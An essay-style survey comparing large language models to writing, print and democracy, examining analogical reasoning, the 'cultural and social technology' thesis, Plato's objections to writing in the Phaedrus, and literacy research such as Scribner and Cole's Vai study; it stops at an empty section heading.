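# Comparing AI to writing, printing, academic publishing and democracy: what the analogies show about control

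## What is being claimed when AI is compared to writing, print or democracy?

People who want to place artificial intelligence (AI) in history usually compare it to something earlier. Some choose a machine or a source of power, such as the steam engine, electricity or the atomic bomb. Others choose writing, printing, the scientific journal or representative democracy. Each of this second group was a systemic reorganisation, meaning that it changed how a whole society stored knowledge or made decisions, whereas a single new device might change one trade. The oldest text people cite for this second kind of comparison is Plato's dialogue the *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, in which Socrates objects to writing. In these comparisons, AI mostly means large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text and are the basis of today's chatbots and agents.

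Policy proposals often start from such comparisons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Calls for an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency and for a government programme like the Manhattan Project draw on the same history. People who think of AI as a bomb will propose treaties and inspectors, while those who think of it as a printing press will propose libel law and copyright.

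### The parts of an argument by analogy

An analogy becomes an argument when someone uses it to infer something new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the usual form: S resembles T in certain known respects, S has some further feature, so T has that feature too, or one like it. Historical arguments about AI can be broken into four parts: a past case, such as the printing press; a present case, the language model; a shared mechanism that produced an effect in the past case; and the conclusion that the present case will have a similar effect.

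An argument from analogy can easily omit the mechanism that connects the likenesses to the conclusion. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These likenesses are real, but Reid named nothing that connects a moon or a rotation with life, so we can't tell whether they bear on the conclusion, and adding more of the same sort wouldn't strengthen the argument.

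The philosopher Mary Hesse made the missing step a requirement in 1966. The features that two cases share must be causally related, in the first case, to the feature that one wants to carry over to the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this condition arguably too strict, since mathematics has good analogies and no causes. But it suits claims about what a technology did to a society, because those claims are causal. Hesse also required that there be no known essential difference between the cases. The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as one system of relations that holds across different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. By that definition, the printing comparison can hold even though a chatbot looks nothing like a book.

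Reid's gap also appears in arguments about AI. In *Closer to Language than Steam*, Fang, Tao and Li (2025) argue that AI is more like written language than the steam engine. Writing let people record on clay and papyrus what they would otherwise have had to remember. Some contemporaries feared the result, but literacy expanded what people could think and do. They expect AI to expand human abilities too, because it takes over some reasoning as writing took over some remembering. The shared feature is cognitive offloading, the use of an outside aid for mental work that a person would otherwise do unaided.

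Literate societies may have become more capable because a written text stays fixed, so that other readers can check it, correct it and build on it, rather than because of the offloading itself. If so, AI offers the same benefit only to the extent that its output also stays fixed. Fang and colleagues add that writing merely stores thoughts while AI generates them, and they count this in AI's favour. But their argument also depends on AI being like writing in this respect.

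A comparison can fail as a prediction and still be useful. Hatz finds that writers on nuclear history use it to supply concepts, to learn from failures and to make ambitious proposals thinkable, and none of these uses needs a close likeness. One example is the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to hand control of dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. Hatz reports one reading in which the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The lesson for AI is that rivals will not accept a scheme as fair if it locks in one country's lead, and this lesson does not depend on software resembling uranium. Copying a nuclear policy outright requires a closer likeness. Inspectors can look for uranium, for example, but an AI system is much harder to detect.

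### Large models as cultural and social technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in March 2025, is the most influential recent case for the second group of comparisons. Its four authors, a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist, argue that large models belong with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. They claim that a model is a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. This is a stronger claim than that AI will have social effects, as most inventions do. They contrast their account with the view of AI as an autonomous agent, which is a separate dispute.

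Their list mixes cultural technologies with social ones. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and library catalogues, store or pass on what other people know. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the four, defines the term more precisely in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). Every technology is cultural in the weak sense that people teach it to one another, Shalizi writes, but a specifically cultural technology changes how people pass knowledge on. Social technologies, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, condense scattered information so that many people can coordinate.

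The claim that a language model is both a cultural and a social technology combines two ideas with different origins. Farrell (2025), in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, traces the cultural half to the psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik, who listed writing, print, libraries, internet search and language itself as examples. The social half comes from Herbert Simon, who worked in both political science and early AI and regarded markets and organisations as systems for processing information. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter, for example, is drawing on thousands of letters by earlier applicants.

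According to Farrell and colleagues, prices, elections and chatbots all rely on lossy summaries, which leave out information that nobody can recover from the summary. In the economist Friedrich Hayek's view of prices, a baker who sees flour become more expensive knows to use less of it without needing to know whether the cause was a drought, a war or a new tax. An election result condenses the opinions of millions of voters into a count that determines who governs. The winners can act on that count, but nobody can tell from it why any one person voted as they did. A language model estimates from an enormous body of text which words are likely to follow which. It retains patterns from the text but not most of the text itself.

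The losses are seldom neutral. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables that looked stable and paid little attention to housing, where trouble was building. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives an older example from the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago. Standard grades let buyers purchase grain they had never seen. But the grades were crude, and the owners of the grain elevators learned to mix just enough good grain into a poor lot to lift it into a better grade. Farmers felt they were being robbed but found it very hard to explain how, because the system looked technical. Language models have their own bias, since they are most accurate on what is common in their training data and least accurate on what is rare or new.

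The analogy relies on lossy summaries as the shared mechanism, but these are found everywhere. Farrell and Shalizi themselves extend the idea to scientific models and to the signals macaques use to track who can beat whom. A feature this common cannot show that AI will change society as much as print did. Farrell and colleagues partly concede this. They cite Wikipedia as a new cultural technology whose effects may be limited, and they say that nobody yet knows whether large models will matter as much as print or markets. The comparison is still useful for asking what any particular system's summaries leave out and who gains from the omission.

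Steam and electricity changed culture but are not themselves ways of storing knowledge or reaching decisions, so people who compare AI to them tend to ask about productivity and the pace of adoption. Farrell and Shalizi object in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that researchers pursuing these questions have paid less attention to the institutions that grew up alongside the machines.

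Those institutions matter most for control. Farrell and colleagues point out that societies built what they call countervailing forces around earlier cultural and social technologies. A countervailing institution is a body, rule or norm that people build to limit the harm of an earlier technology. For print, they name editors, peer review and libel law. For markets, democracies and bureaucracies, they name election law, deposit insurance and the American Securities and Exchange Commission. These worked unevenly and needed constant revision. Farrell and colleagues maintain that they also took "concerted and sustained efforts" by people inside and outside the technologies.

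They make this large historical claim in one paragraph, with no case history. Other accounts describe less struggle. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) reviews upheavals including writing, printing, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons, and concludes that disruptive shifts eventually became governable through new norms and institutions, though good outcomes are not automatic. But "eventually" can mean after a century of harm, and it leaves open whether the institutions came because people fought for them or would have come anyway. Only the details of each case can settle that.

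### Saying which property carries the comparison

*AI is (not) the new*, by three researchers at Google (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026), aims to repair the loose middle step. It criticises "gestalt analogies", which convey how big a change is without isolating the property that makes the two cases alike. Calling AI the new printing press could mean that it copies things on a vast scale, that it upsets established authorities on knowledge, or that culture will change fast. Each reading implies a different policy, so a policy based on the wrong reading will address the wrong problem.

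Their remedy is to describe any technology by three coordinates. The site is the human practice the technology intervenes in, the logic is the principle by which it organises that practice, and the mechanism is the concrete operation that carries out the principle. The site has to be specified because the same device can have different effects in different practices. The telegraph sped up news and encouraged bare factual reports, and in the commodity markets it helped give rise to modern speculation.

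Their main worked example sets the library card catalogue against the language model, with the search engine in between:

| | Card catalogue | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Finding information | Finding information | Finding information |
| Logic | Pointing to a source | Pointing to a source | Inferring a probable answer |
| Mechanism | Cards that refer to books | Ranked links to pages | Prediction of the next fragment of text |

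Search engines replaced card catalogues, but they still pointed readers to a document with an author and an address. A language model blends patterns from all its training text before it answers, so the reader gets a finished statement with no trail back to its sources. The reader can't tell from the wording whether the statement derives from a peer-reviewed paper or a chat forum.

Shalizi uses the same object to make the opposite point. Card catalogues, like language models, put inquirers in touch with the works of other minds, and Shalizi thinks fearing that the models will turn into uncontrollable intelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about a catalogue running wild. The two uses are compatible because Shalizi compares at the level of the site and Qadri and colleagues at the level of the logic, so someone who says only that AI "is like a library catalogue" could mean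 either.

The three coordinates also help to separate structural consequences from contingent ones. A structural consequence follows from how a technology works, and nobody can remove it while the technology is in use. A contingent consequence depends on choices and conditions that could have been different. Qadri and colleagues illustrate both with the printing press. The production of thousands of identical copies was structural, while the splitting of the Catholic Church was contingent because it also took translators who put religious texts into everyday languages and local princes who protected the movement politically.

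They class the loss of provenance, the record of where a claim came from, as structural in language models. A developer can have the model retrieve documents and answer from them, but the model still rewrites what it retrieved, so they consider the loss partial rather than total. A real remedy would have to change the mechanism, for instance by confining the model to summarising a fixed database that people can audit.

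That classification can be challenged. Shalizi notes that people with the right access can use a technique called influence functions to trace a model's output back to texts in its training data and measure the connection. If so, ordinary users are less able to trace an output's sources than the company that owns the model, and part of the difficulty comes from decisions about access. Qadri and colleagues allow for such disputes by asking whether these systems are inherently opaque or whether their opacity reflects choices not to publish training data and not to invest in tools for inspecting models.

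### Four senses of control

Most people who raise these comparisons want to know whether anyone was in control the last time. "Control" can mean at least four things:

- Prevention is keeping a technology or institution out of a society altogether.
- Restriction is limiting who may use it, or for what.
- Shaping is changing its form or its effects through rules, design and institutions.
- Reversal is undoing the change once it has spread.

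The answers can differ within a single case, as they do in the nuclear history that Hatz reviews. Before the first bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. That effort had limited or ambiguous success at best, and prevention failed. Restriction did better, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of the weapons with relative success, though on one account only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in it. Shaping has a mixed record, since American cooperation on nuclear safety worked in some instances and failed in others, and reversal has not happened. The same four questions apply to writing, printing, academic publishing and democracy, and success at one kind of control is poor evidence of success at another.

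Structural consequences limit shaping. Libel law can punish a printer for a false pamphlet, but it cannot make a press produce copies that differ from one another. When an effect is structural, a society can reduce the resulting harm, switch to a different mechanism, or fall back on the other three kinds of control. Contingent consequences leave much more room for shaping, unless technological determinism is right that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines how societies change.

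Qadri and colleagues observe that large technical systems start out malleable and harden into infrastructure whose assumptions people stop noticing. Such systems are therefore easiest to shape early, when least is known about their effects, and become harder to reverse as more institutions depend on them. Qadri and colleagues think generative AI has not yet hardened in this way. They offer no measure of how quickly it might, and the pace could well differ between a company's design decision and a habit that millions of people have picked up.

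## What did Plato object to in writing?

Plato wrote the *Phaedrus* around 370 BC as a conversation between his teacher Socrates, who left no writings, and Phaedrus, a young enthusiast for clever speeches. The objections to writing fill only a few pages near the end, from 274c to 277a. These page numbers and letters come from a sixteenth-century edition. Scholars use them to cite Plato, and most translations still print them.

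### A dialogue about making speeches

*Rhetoric and Philosophy in Plato's Phaedrus* points out that rhetoric, the art of persuading with words, is a main concern of the dialogue from its opening scene. Phaedrus has just heard the speechwriter Lysias perform a showpiece speech and is carrying a copy under his cloak. He reads it aloud, and Socrates answers with two speeches, the second a long myth about love and the soul. Socrates and Phaedrus spend the rest of the dialogue discussing what makes any speech good or bad.

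Writing first comes up at 257d, when Phaedrus remarks that powerful politicians are ashamed to leave written speeches behind. Socrates reminds him of famous lawgivers who felt no such shame, and concludes at 258d that speaking and writing are shameful only when done badly. He then describes what a good speaker needs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* sets out in detail. The speaker must know the truth about the subject and the different types of soul, recognise on the spot which type is listening, and choose words that suit it. Only a philosopher could meet this standard, and an author who writes for strangers cannot recognise each reader's type of soul or choose words to suit it.

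### Thamus on memory and wisdom

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story he claims to have heard (274c) about Theuth, an Egyptian god who invented arithmetic, geometry, astronomy, draughts, dice and, most important, letters. Theuth brings his inventions to Thamus, the king of all Egypt, and urges him to pass them on to the other Egyptians. Thamus asks what each is good for and praises or blames it accordingly. Theuth promises that letters will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories (274e). Thamus replies that one person may be able to invent an art and another to judge its benefit or harm. He says that Theuth, as the father of letters, is fond of them and so has credited them with the opposite of their real effect.

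At 275a, Thamus objects that people who trust in written marks will stop exercising their own memories. He says Theuth has found an aid to reminding (*hypomnēsis*, a prompt from outside), not to memory (*mnēmē*, what a person can call up from within). Plato has more in mind than forgotten facts, because in Socrates's earlier myth every human soul saw the truth before birth, and learning means recovering that knowledge, which good questioning can help to bring out. On this view, someone who looks up a definition of justice has acquired only words. A reader who doubts that souls existed before birth can still accept the weaker complaint that people lose abilities they no longer practise.

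Thamus's other complaint is that pupils will read a great deal "without instruction" and appear wise when they are mostly ignorant. This doesn't follow from his point about memory, because a reader could remember a whole library and understand none of it. Tanja Staehler, in *Theuth Versus Thamus*, notes that such pupils are the opposite of Socrates, since they know nothing and are unaware of it. She also notes that a careless student can pick up half-understood hearsay from conversation as easily as from books, which weakens the argument. Thamus has a good case against using books in place of teachers, but a much weaker one against reading with a teacher's help.

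At 275b Phaedrus teases Socrates for making up the story, as he does tales from Egypt or anywhere else he pleases. Socrates answers that people in simpler times would listen to an oak or a rock if it spoke the truth, whereas Phaedrus cares who is speaking and where he comes from. According to a note to Nehamas and Woodruff's translation of Plato, Plato probably did invent the story, drawing on Egyptian and Greek myths. It is therefore evidence of an argument among educated Greeks, not of how Egypt received writing.

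### Socrates on silence, strangers and missing fathers

At 275c Socrates, now speaking for himself, says that only a simpleton would expect anything clear and certain from written words, which are useful only for reminding someone who already knows the subject. He then gives three reasons, all about the relation between a text and its reader.

Plato's best-known objection compares writing to painting (*Phaedrus* 275d). Painted figures look alive but remain solemnly silent when someone asks them a question. Written words likewise seem to come from an intelligent speaker, but a reader who wants something explained finds only the same words again. In both cases, the lifelike appearance misleads people into expecting an answer. Staehler adds that this sameness is also a strength, because readers can return to a fixed text and examine it, and its silence may push them to think for themselves.

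His next point, at 275e, is that once a text is written it travels everywhere, to people who understand it and to people who have no business with it. Phaedrus, for example, has already carried Lysias's speech out of the city under his cloak. Staehler, discussing the political philosopher Leo Strauss, takes Plato's point as a remark about teaching, since readers start from different places and a text offers all of them the same thing. Some other readers find it snobbish, as though philosophy were only for the few. The point also follows from the account of rhetoric just before it, in which a good speaker must adapt to the listener.

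Finally, when people misread or abuse a text, it needs its "father", the author, to defend it. Thomas Sutherland (2022), in *Plato's Prescription*, points to an everyday case in another of Plato's dialogues, the *Statesman*. A doctor going abroad writes instructions for his patients, returns sooner than he expected and finds their condition changed. He would naturally replace the instructions with better ones. While he was away, the patients had only the old instructions and nobody to ask about them.

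### The gardens of Adonis

Socrates prefers speech written "in the mind of the learner", which he says can defend itself and knows when to speak and when to be silent (276a). To explain how it differs from writing, he asks Phaedrus to think of a sensible farmer. For the festival of Adonis, Greeks sowed seeds in pots or window boxes at the height of summer, and the plants shot up in about eight days and soon withered. The farmer might do this for fun, but he would sow the seed he cared about in suitable soil, at the right season, and wait eight months for the crop.

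Socrates compares writing to growing plants in pots for amusement. At 276d he allows that a person who knows what is just and good will plant "gardens of letters" as a pastime, to serve as reminders for a forgetful old age and for others following the same path. He thinks this a finer pastime than drinking parties, but he considers dialectic the serious work. By dialectic Plato means inquiry through question and answer with a suitable partner. At 276e to 277a Socrates says that it plants words that can defend themselves and that yield seed, so that they grow again in other minds without end.

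Socrates prefers conversation because of how it spreads knowledge. A pupil who has argued a question through can teach it to someone else and answer objections the teacher never heard, so the understanding outlives them both. Socrates thinks a text lasts only as marks, so knowledge survives better through conversation than through writing, the opposite of what one would expect.

Socrates' objection applies to some speech as well as to writing. At 277e he puts the rhapsodes, who recited Homer from memory to large audiences, on the same footing as books, because they aim to sway their listeners and nobody can question them or learn from them. He objects to words that an audience can only receive and cannot examine, which include most writing and a good deal of public speaking.

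Only some of these objections apply to writing of any kind. A written text always gives the same answer, since one that changed to suit each question would no longer be writing as Plato knew it. It is also almost unavoidable that texts reach unintended readers, because people can carry off or copy anything portable. The loss of memory, the false show of wisdom and the author's absence depend more on how people teach and use writing. Schools can go on training memory, teachers can read with pupils, and a living author can answer critics in person. Socrates proposes arrangements of this kind, which leave the text unchanged but add conversation about it.

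### Did Plato reject writing?

Many people who cite the passage assume that Plato condemned writing. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan wrote in 1954 that Plato saw writing as a mainly destructive revolution. Régis Debray, a French writer on media, treats the story of Thamus as the original case of philosophers' distrust of anything that comes between a speaker and a listener. Sutherland quotes both and disagrees that Plato condemned writing outright.

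Plato's own words support Sutherland and are inconsistent with a blanket rejection of writing. Socrates says at 258d that writing is no disgrace, and at 276d that a wise person enjoys doing it. At 278c he even offers the name "philosopher" to authors if they wrote with knowledge, can defend what they wrote in discussion, and can show by their own speech that the written version is worth little. Elsewhere Plato treats notes and records as respectable tools. In the opening of the *Theaetetus*, for instance, Euclid of Megara explains how he wrote up a conversation that Socrates had reported to him. He made notes as soon as he got home, filled them out from memory, and on later visits to Athens asked Socrates about the parts he had forgotten and corrected the text.

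Plato defends writing, but only within very narrow limits. If the best books only remind people of what they already know, nobody can learn a new subject properly from a book. Most modern readers would reject that conclusion, and it is a problem for the view that Plato was a moderate who merely wanted people to read with care. Euclid's method shows the condition Plato had in mind. His notes were reliable because their source was still alive and willing to talk.

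Sutherland assumes that Plato meant his dialogues to be read aloud at the Academy, the school he founded, where listeners could argue over them. He also reports the philosopher Bernard Stiegler's suggestion that Plato founded the school partly to counteract the harm that writing did. If so, the Academy was an early countervailing institution, but Stiegler's suggestion is a conjecture about Plato's motives, and nothing in the *Phaedrus* confirms it.

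### Why did he write it down?

Oddly, Plato put these objections in a book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that scholars still disagree on whether the criticism applies to his own dialogues in full, in part or not at all.

Some think the dialogue form avoids the problem. Strauss held that a Platonic dialogue, properly read, is as adaptable as speech. Elay Shech, a philosopher who wrote about the passage for the John Templeton Foundation, reports a similar answer from his former teacher David Roochnik. In Roochnik's account, Socrates often gives mediocre arguments on purpose. Some readers accept them and move on, while others object and think further, which starts a second conversation between Plato and the reader. This explains why Plato wrote dialogues rather than treatises. But it answers the complaint that writing reaches unsuitable readers better than the complaint that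 writing can't answer questions, because a reader who objects to a bad argument still finds the same argument on the page.

Scholars of the Tübingen School in Germany instead took the criticism at face value and concluded that Plato kept his most important teaching out of the dialogues. Much of their evidence comes from the Seventh Letter, a long letter under Plato's name about his dealings with Dionysius II, the ruler of Syracuse in Sicily. According to the letter, Dionysius had a single conversation with Plato about philosophy, and Plato later heard that he had written a treatise on the subject as if it were his own. The writer, speaking as Plato, replies at 341c that he has never written a treatise on these matters and never will. He says that understanding comes suddenly, after long shared study, like a flame lit by a leaping spark.

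The argument that follows distinguishes the circle itself from the word "circle", its definition (the figure whose edge is everywhere equally far from its centre), drawings of it, and our knowledge of it. Words are conventions, and people could just as well have called round things "straight". A definition is made of words, so it is no more stable than they are. Every drawn circle is imperfect too. The letter concludes at 343a that no sensible person will trust his deepest thoughts to language, least of all to language that nobody can alter, such as writing.

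The letter's argument differs from that of the *Phaedrus*, though readers often cite it as a second statement of the same argument. The letter criticizes all language, spoken as well as written, and treats writing as the worst case. It also rejects the one use Socrates allowed for books, as memory aids. At 344d to 344e it denies that Dionysius can have written his treatise for that purpose, because nobody who has once grasped these truths could forget them. Staehler judges the letter reasonably reliable, though scholars still dispute whether Plato wrote it. She also objects that a letter has a particular addressee, so the complaint about wandering texts does not apply to it, and that nobody can establish what an author meant to hide.

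Sutherland's solution does not assume that Plato had a hidden doctrine. Plato must have known that copies of the *Phaedrus* would reach strangers after his death. On this reading, he wrote a text that undermines itself so that readers would notice the problem and ask how far to trust it. This fits the requirement at 278c that a good author be able to show how little the written version is worth. Only Plato could confirm whether he intended this effect.

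### Remedy, poison or neither

Theuth and Thamus both call writing a *pharmakon*. The Greek word covered medicines, poisons, charms and painters' pigments, and English translators usually choose "elixir" or "potion" here. The French philosopher Jacques Derrida based a well-known reading on the word in his essay *Plato's Pharmacy* (1968). He complained that the French translator Léon Robin had left out the word's harmful sense by writing *remède*, "remedy". Derrida argued that nobody can settle whether the *pharmakon* is good or bad. He didn't think Plato intended this ambiguity as wordplay, and he argued that it unsettles the oppositions, such as speech over writing, on which Plato's philosophy depends.

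Fortune (2026) has applied this to AI writing tools, arguing that the same tool helps people who already have knowledge and judgement but produces fluent text without understanding for those who use it as a substitute. That may well be right about the tools, but it is less convincing as an account of what Thamus says. Sutherland finds that the Greek of 275a contrasts memory with reminding. Thamus tells Theuth that the drug works, but for something other than what Theuth claimed. He never calls writing a poison. Sutherland also points out that much of Derrida's case rests on Robin's choice of word, and "elixir" leaves open whether the drug cures or harms.

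Derrida's reading has better support elsewhere in the dialogue. At 230d, long before the Egyptian story, Socrates jokes that Phaedrus has found the *pharmakon* to lure him out of the city, meaning the scroll under Phaedrus's cloak. Staehler keeps the idea of ambiguity but ties it to how texts work. A text can survive and travel because it is a physical object, and for the same reason people can misread it with nobody there to protest. Her version would hold even if Plato had used a different word.

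### Was it a moral panic?

Writers on technology often present Plato's passage as the first moral panic, or exaggerated public alarm, about a new medium, and imply that people who worry today will look equally foolish. Charles Ess (2019), in *history of Plato's Phaedrus as example of moral / media panic?*, asked fellow internet researchers where this habit came from and gave three reasons for doubting this reading. The story belongs to a larger dialogue, where it serves as a gentle rebuke to Phaedrus for trying to impress Socrates with a speech he had copied from someone else. It is a *mythos*, an oral story of the kind Plato often used when reasoned argument reached an impasse. And it would be strange for the author of so many sophisticated dialogues to think writing wholly suspect.

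Ess (2026), in *new chapter on the Phaedrus, new media technologies, analogies for AI*, dates the moral-panic label to about 2012 and calls it deeply mistaken. Ess reads the *Phaedrus* as a story about growing up, in which a young man learns the strengths and limits of speech and writing so that he can use both to seek wisdom and a good life.

The point about context is the strongest of the three, because the panic reading depends on ignoring the lines at 258d and 276d. The fact that Plato was himself a writer is weaker evidence, since people often attack a medium while using it. Taken alone, Thamus does sound alarmed. He predicts harm without offering figures or cases, and nobody in the story answers him. The panic reading fits him tolerably well, but it fits Socrates badly, since Socrates goes on to find a use for writing. Even if Plato was panicking, that would prove little about the present.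 Michael Sacasas observes in *Re-sourcing the Mind* that if Plato was wrong about writing, it doesn't follow that later critics are wrong about later technologies.

### The inventor and the judge

The political philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026), in *On The Governance of LLMs, and The University (of Chicago)*, starts with the question of who gets to decide, which most discussions of the story skip to focus on memory. He reads Theuth as the inventor and King Thamus as the regulator. Thamus listens to Theuth on what each art is for but judges the harm himself, because inventors tend to see only the benefits. Schliesser also thinks Thamus worries that officials who rule through written reports may mistake the reports for the facts. People who get more done with a new technology tend to boast about it, which Schliesser thinks can unsettle a society even when their confidence is justified.

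Schliesser concedes that the model is idealised. Thamus is a god as well as a king, and actual rulers can't foresee consequences as he does in the story. They may not foresee the harm at all. And if a technology changes what a community values, people will later judge it by a different standard from the one they would have used beforehand.

Neil Postman, an American critic of media, opened his early 1990s book *Technopoly* with the same scene. He agreed with Thamus that writing damages memory and creates false wisdom, but thought the king was wrong to see it only as a burden. Postman argued that every technology is both a burden and a blessing, and he called people who see only one side "one-eyed prophets". He thought the modern world had far too many Theuths, though he admitted, as *Winners, Losers, and One-Eyed Prophets* (2019) notes, that there are one-eyed sceptics too. He also took from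 Thamus the warning that inventors are poor at predicting the effects of their inventions. A passage reproduced in *The Judgment of Thamus* (2017) gives the example of Johannes Gutenberg, a devout Catholic who would have been horrified to hear Martin Luther praise printing as a gift from God.

Postman is a little hard on Thamus. The phrase "a burden to society" comes from the translation Postman used; in others, Thamus says only that such people will be difficult to get along with. Thamus also grants that writing has the small benefit of reminding people. But Postman's main criticism stands. Taking the decision away from the inventor isn't enough, because a judge who weighs only harm is no better placed to decide than an inventor who weighs only benefit.

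Plato never says whether Thamus allowed writing to spread. In the text, the king praises and blames inventions but issues no ban, licence or penalty, although Schliesser describes him as deciding whether an invention may circulate. At 275c, Socrates calls the king's speech a prophecy, which is a forecast and not an order. Plato's readers knew that Egyptians wrote, so the king in the story either forbade letters and failed to stop them, or allowed them despite believing they would do harm.

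## What did writing change, and did anyone control it?

Greeks had been using their alphabet for nearly four centuries by the time Plato wrote the *Phaedrus*. In the 1960s several scholars argued that writing had larger effects than Thamus feared, and mostly better ones. They thought it made logic, history and philosophy possible, including Plato's own. The psychologist David Olson, in *Language Literacy Mind*, calls this the literacy hypothesis, the idea that changes in how people think and organise themselves come largely from changes in how they communicate, above all from writing.

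### How reading might have changed thinking

*The Consequences of Literacy*, by the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt (1963), gives the best-known version. It starts with how accounts of the past change when people keep them only in memory. Around 1900, the Gonja of northern Ghana told British recorders that the founder of their state had seven sons, one for each division whose chief could become ruler of the whole. Sixty years later, two of those divisions had disappeared, and the founder in the story had five sons. People had forgotten what no longer mattered, without anyone lying, and they couldn't notice the change because they had no older version to compare with the new one.

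British officials in Nigeria wrote down the genealogies that the Tiv argued over in court. Forty years later, officials still relied on those lists, but the Tiv insisted they were wrong. The Tiv used spoken genealogies to reflect current relations between families, so the spoken versions had kept changing as those relations changed.

A written text doesn't adjust in this way. Once Greeks had put Homer on papyrus, readers could compare passages and find that the stories about the gods conflicted. Around 500 BC Hecataeus called the tales the Greeks told ridiculous and wrote down the account he thought true. Thucydides later left out whatever he could not check. Goody and Watt argue that doubters exist everywhere, but in a literate society each one leaves a text for the next to attack, so criticism builds up. They attribute much of this to the alphabet, because many people can learn to read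 a script with few signs. They also list other causes, such as cheap papyrus, reviving trade and weak central government, and they call their generalisations "extremely tentative and hypothetical".

In *The Alphabetic Mind* (1986), the classicist Eric Havelock proposes a different mechanism. Before writing, a society could keep only what people could memorise, and rhythm and stories are easier to memorise than definitions. In Hesiod's *Works and Days*, an early Greek poem, justice is a girl whom men drag away and who later complains to Zeus, whereas in Plato's *Republic* Socrates can ask whether justice *is* telling the truth and returning what one has borrowed. Havelock thinks the alphabet made definitions like this worth keeping. The change was slow because, according to his *Preface to Plato*, it needed many people who could read fluently and not just a few who could write.

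Havelock partly admits a gap in his evidence. He says that epic verse was an artificial language made for memorising, not the way people talked. So the lack of definitions in Homer shows only what poets preserved, and Greeks may have argued about the meaning of justice in conversation for centuries without leaving a record.

Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and literary scholar, applies the argument to individual minds in *Orality and Literacy*. He stresses that writing separates words from their speaker. Readers can't interrupt a page, and they usually read it alone. In his account, they absorb the habits this encourages until they think like writers even when they speak. Ong concludes that Plato's analytic method, and with it his attack on writing, depended on the effects of writing. *Orality and Literacy* also contains the school's boldest claim, that extended classification and explanation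 are impossible without reading and writing. The Indian grammarian Pāṇini is a possible counterexample. In about the fourth or fifth century BC, he analysed Sanskrit in some four thousand terse rules, which students memorised. Scholars still disagree about whether he used writing to compose them.

It is also unclear how many Greeks could read. Goody and Watt thought that most free citizens of fifth-century Athens could read the laws. The historian William Harris later estimated that roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the population of classical Attica, the region around Athens, was literate. If Harris is roughly right, a small reading public produced the new ways of thinking, so mass literacy cannot explain them.

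### Readers who never went to school

All three accounts compare whole civilisations, so they can't separate the effects of reading from those of the cities, trade and schools that came with it. The Vai of north-western Liberia made a closer comparison possible. They had invented their own script about 150 years earlier, with a sign for each syllable, and they taught it to one another outside school. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, compared Vai adults who could read with neighbours who couldn't, but who lived in the same villages and farmed the same way.

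Some Vai read Arabic or English instead, and some read more than one script. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Unpackaging literacy*, describe how people learned and used each:

| | Vai script | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | From a friend or relative, in two weeks to two months | In Qur'anic classes, by reciting verses | In government and mission schools |
| Used for | Letters, accounts, diaries, family histories | Prayer and religious study, some letters | Government and jobs outside the villages |

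The first stage surveyed more than 700 adults and tested their sorting and verbal reasoning, which psychologists had treated as signs of abstract thought. People who had been to school did better, but readers of the Vai script did not differ significantly from people who could not read. According to Spinuzzi's (2018) summary of Scribner and Cole's 1981 book, only living in a town was consistently associated with sorting things by category.

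Next the researchers tested whether reading makes people more aware of language. They asked people to define words, reason from syllogisms, separate a thing from its name and explain what was wrong with a faulty sentence. Vai readers were consistently better only at explaining the faulty sentences. LCHC's *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history by the laboratory Cole worked in, offers a likely reason: Vai readers often discussed whether a letter was in "proper" Vai.

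After a year with few results, Scribner and Cole reversed their method, first watching what people did with each script and then designing tests based on those uses. Since Vai readers mostly wrote letters, the researchers taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it. Vai readers gave much more information than non-readers, and they usually began by saying what sort of game it was, much as a Vai letter opens with its purpose.

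Another test was based on how people read the Vai script. It has no spaces between words and no marks for tone, so readers say the syllables aloud in different ways until they make sense. When the researchers played recordings of sentences broken into slow, separate syllables, experienced Vai readers understood them better than other readers did. They had no such advantage when the breaks fell between whole words.

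The people who did best at a task tended to be those whose reading had given them practice at something similar, but some people who could not read scored highly on every test. This is strong evidence against the claim that learning to read reorganises a person's mind. Readers did not do better on everything, even though adults had chosen whether to learn the script and one would expect the curious and able to choose it more often, which should have raised readers' scores on every test.

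The study is a weaker test of Goody and Watt's argument because Vai texts rarely circulated and most readers wrote only to people they already knew, so no public had formed around conflicting books. Scribner and Cole themselves distinguish how a way of reasoning first arose from how people learn it now. Writing may have helped to create one in ancient Greece that people today may pick up from listening to a teacher or watching television.

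### Finnegan, Street and the choice of uses

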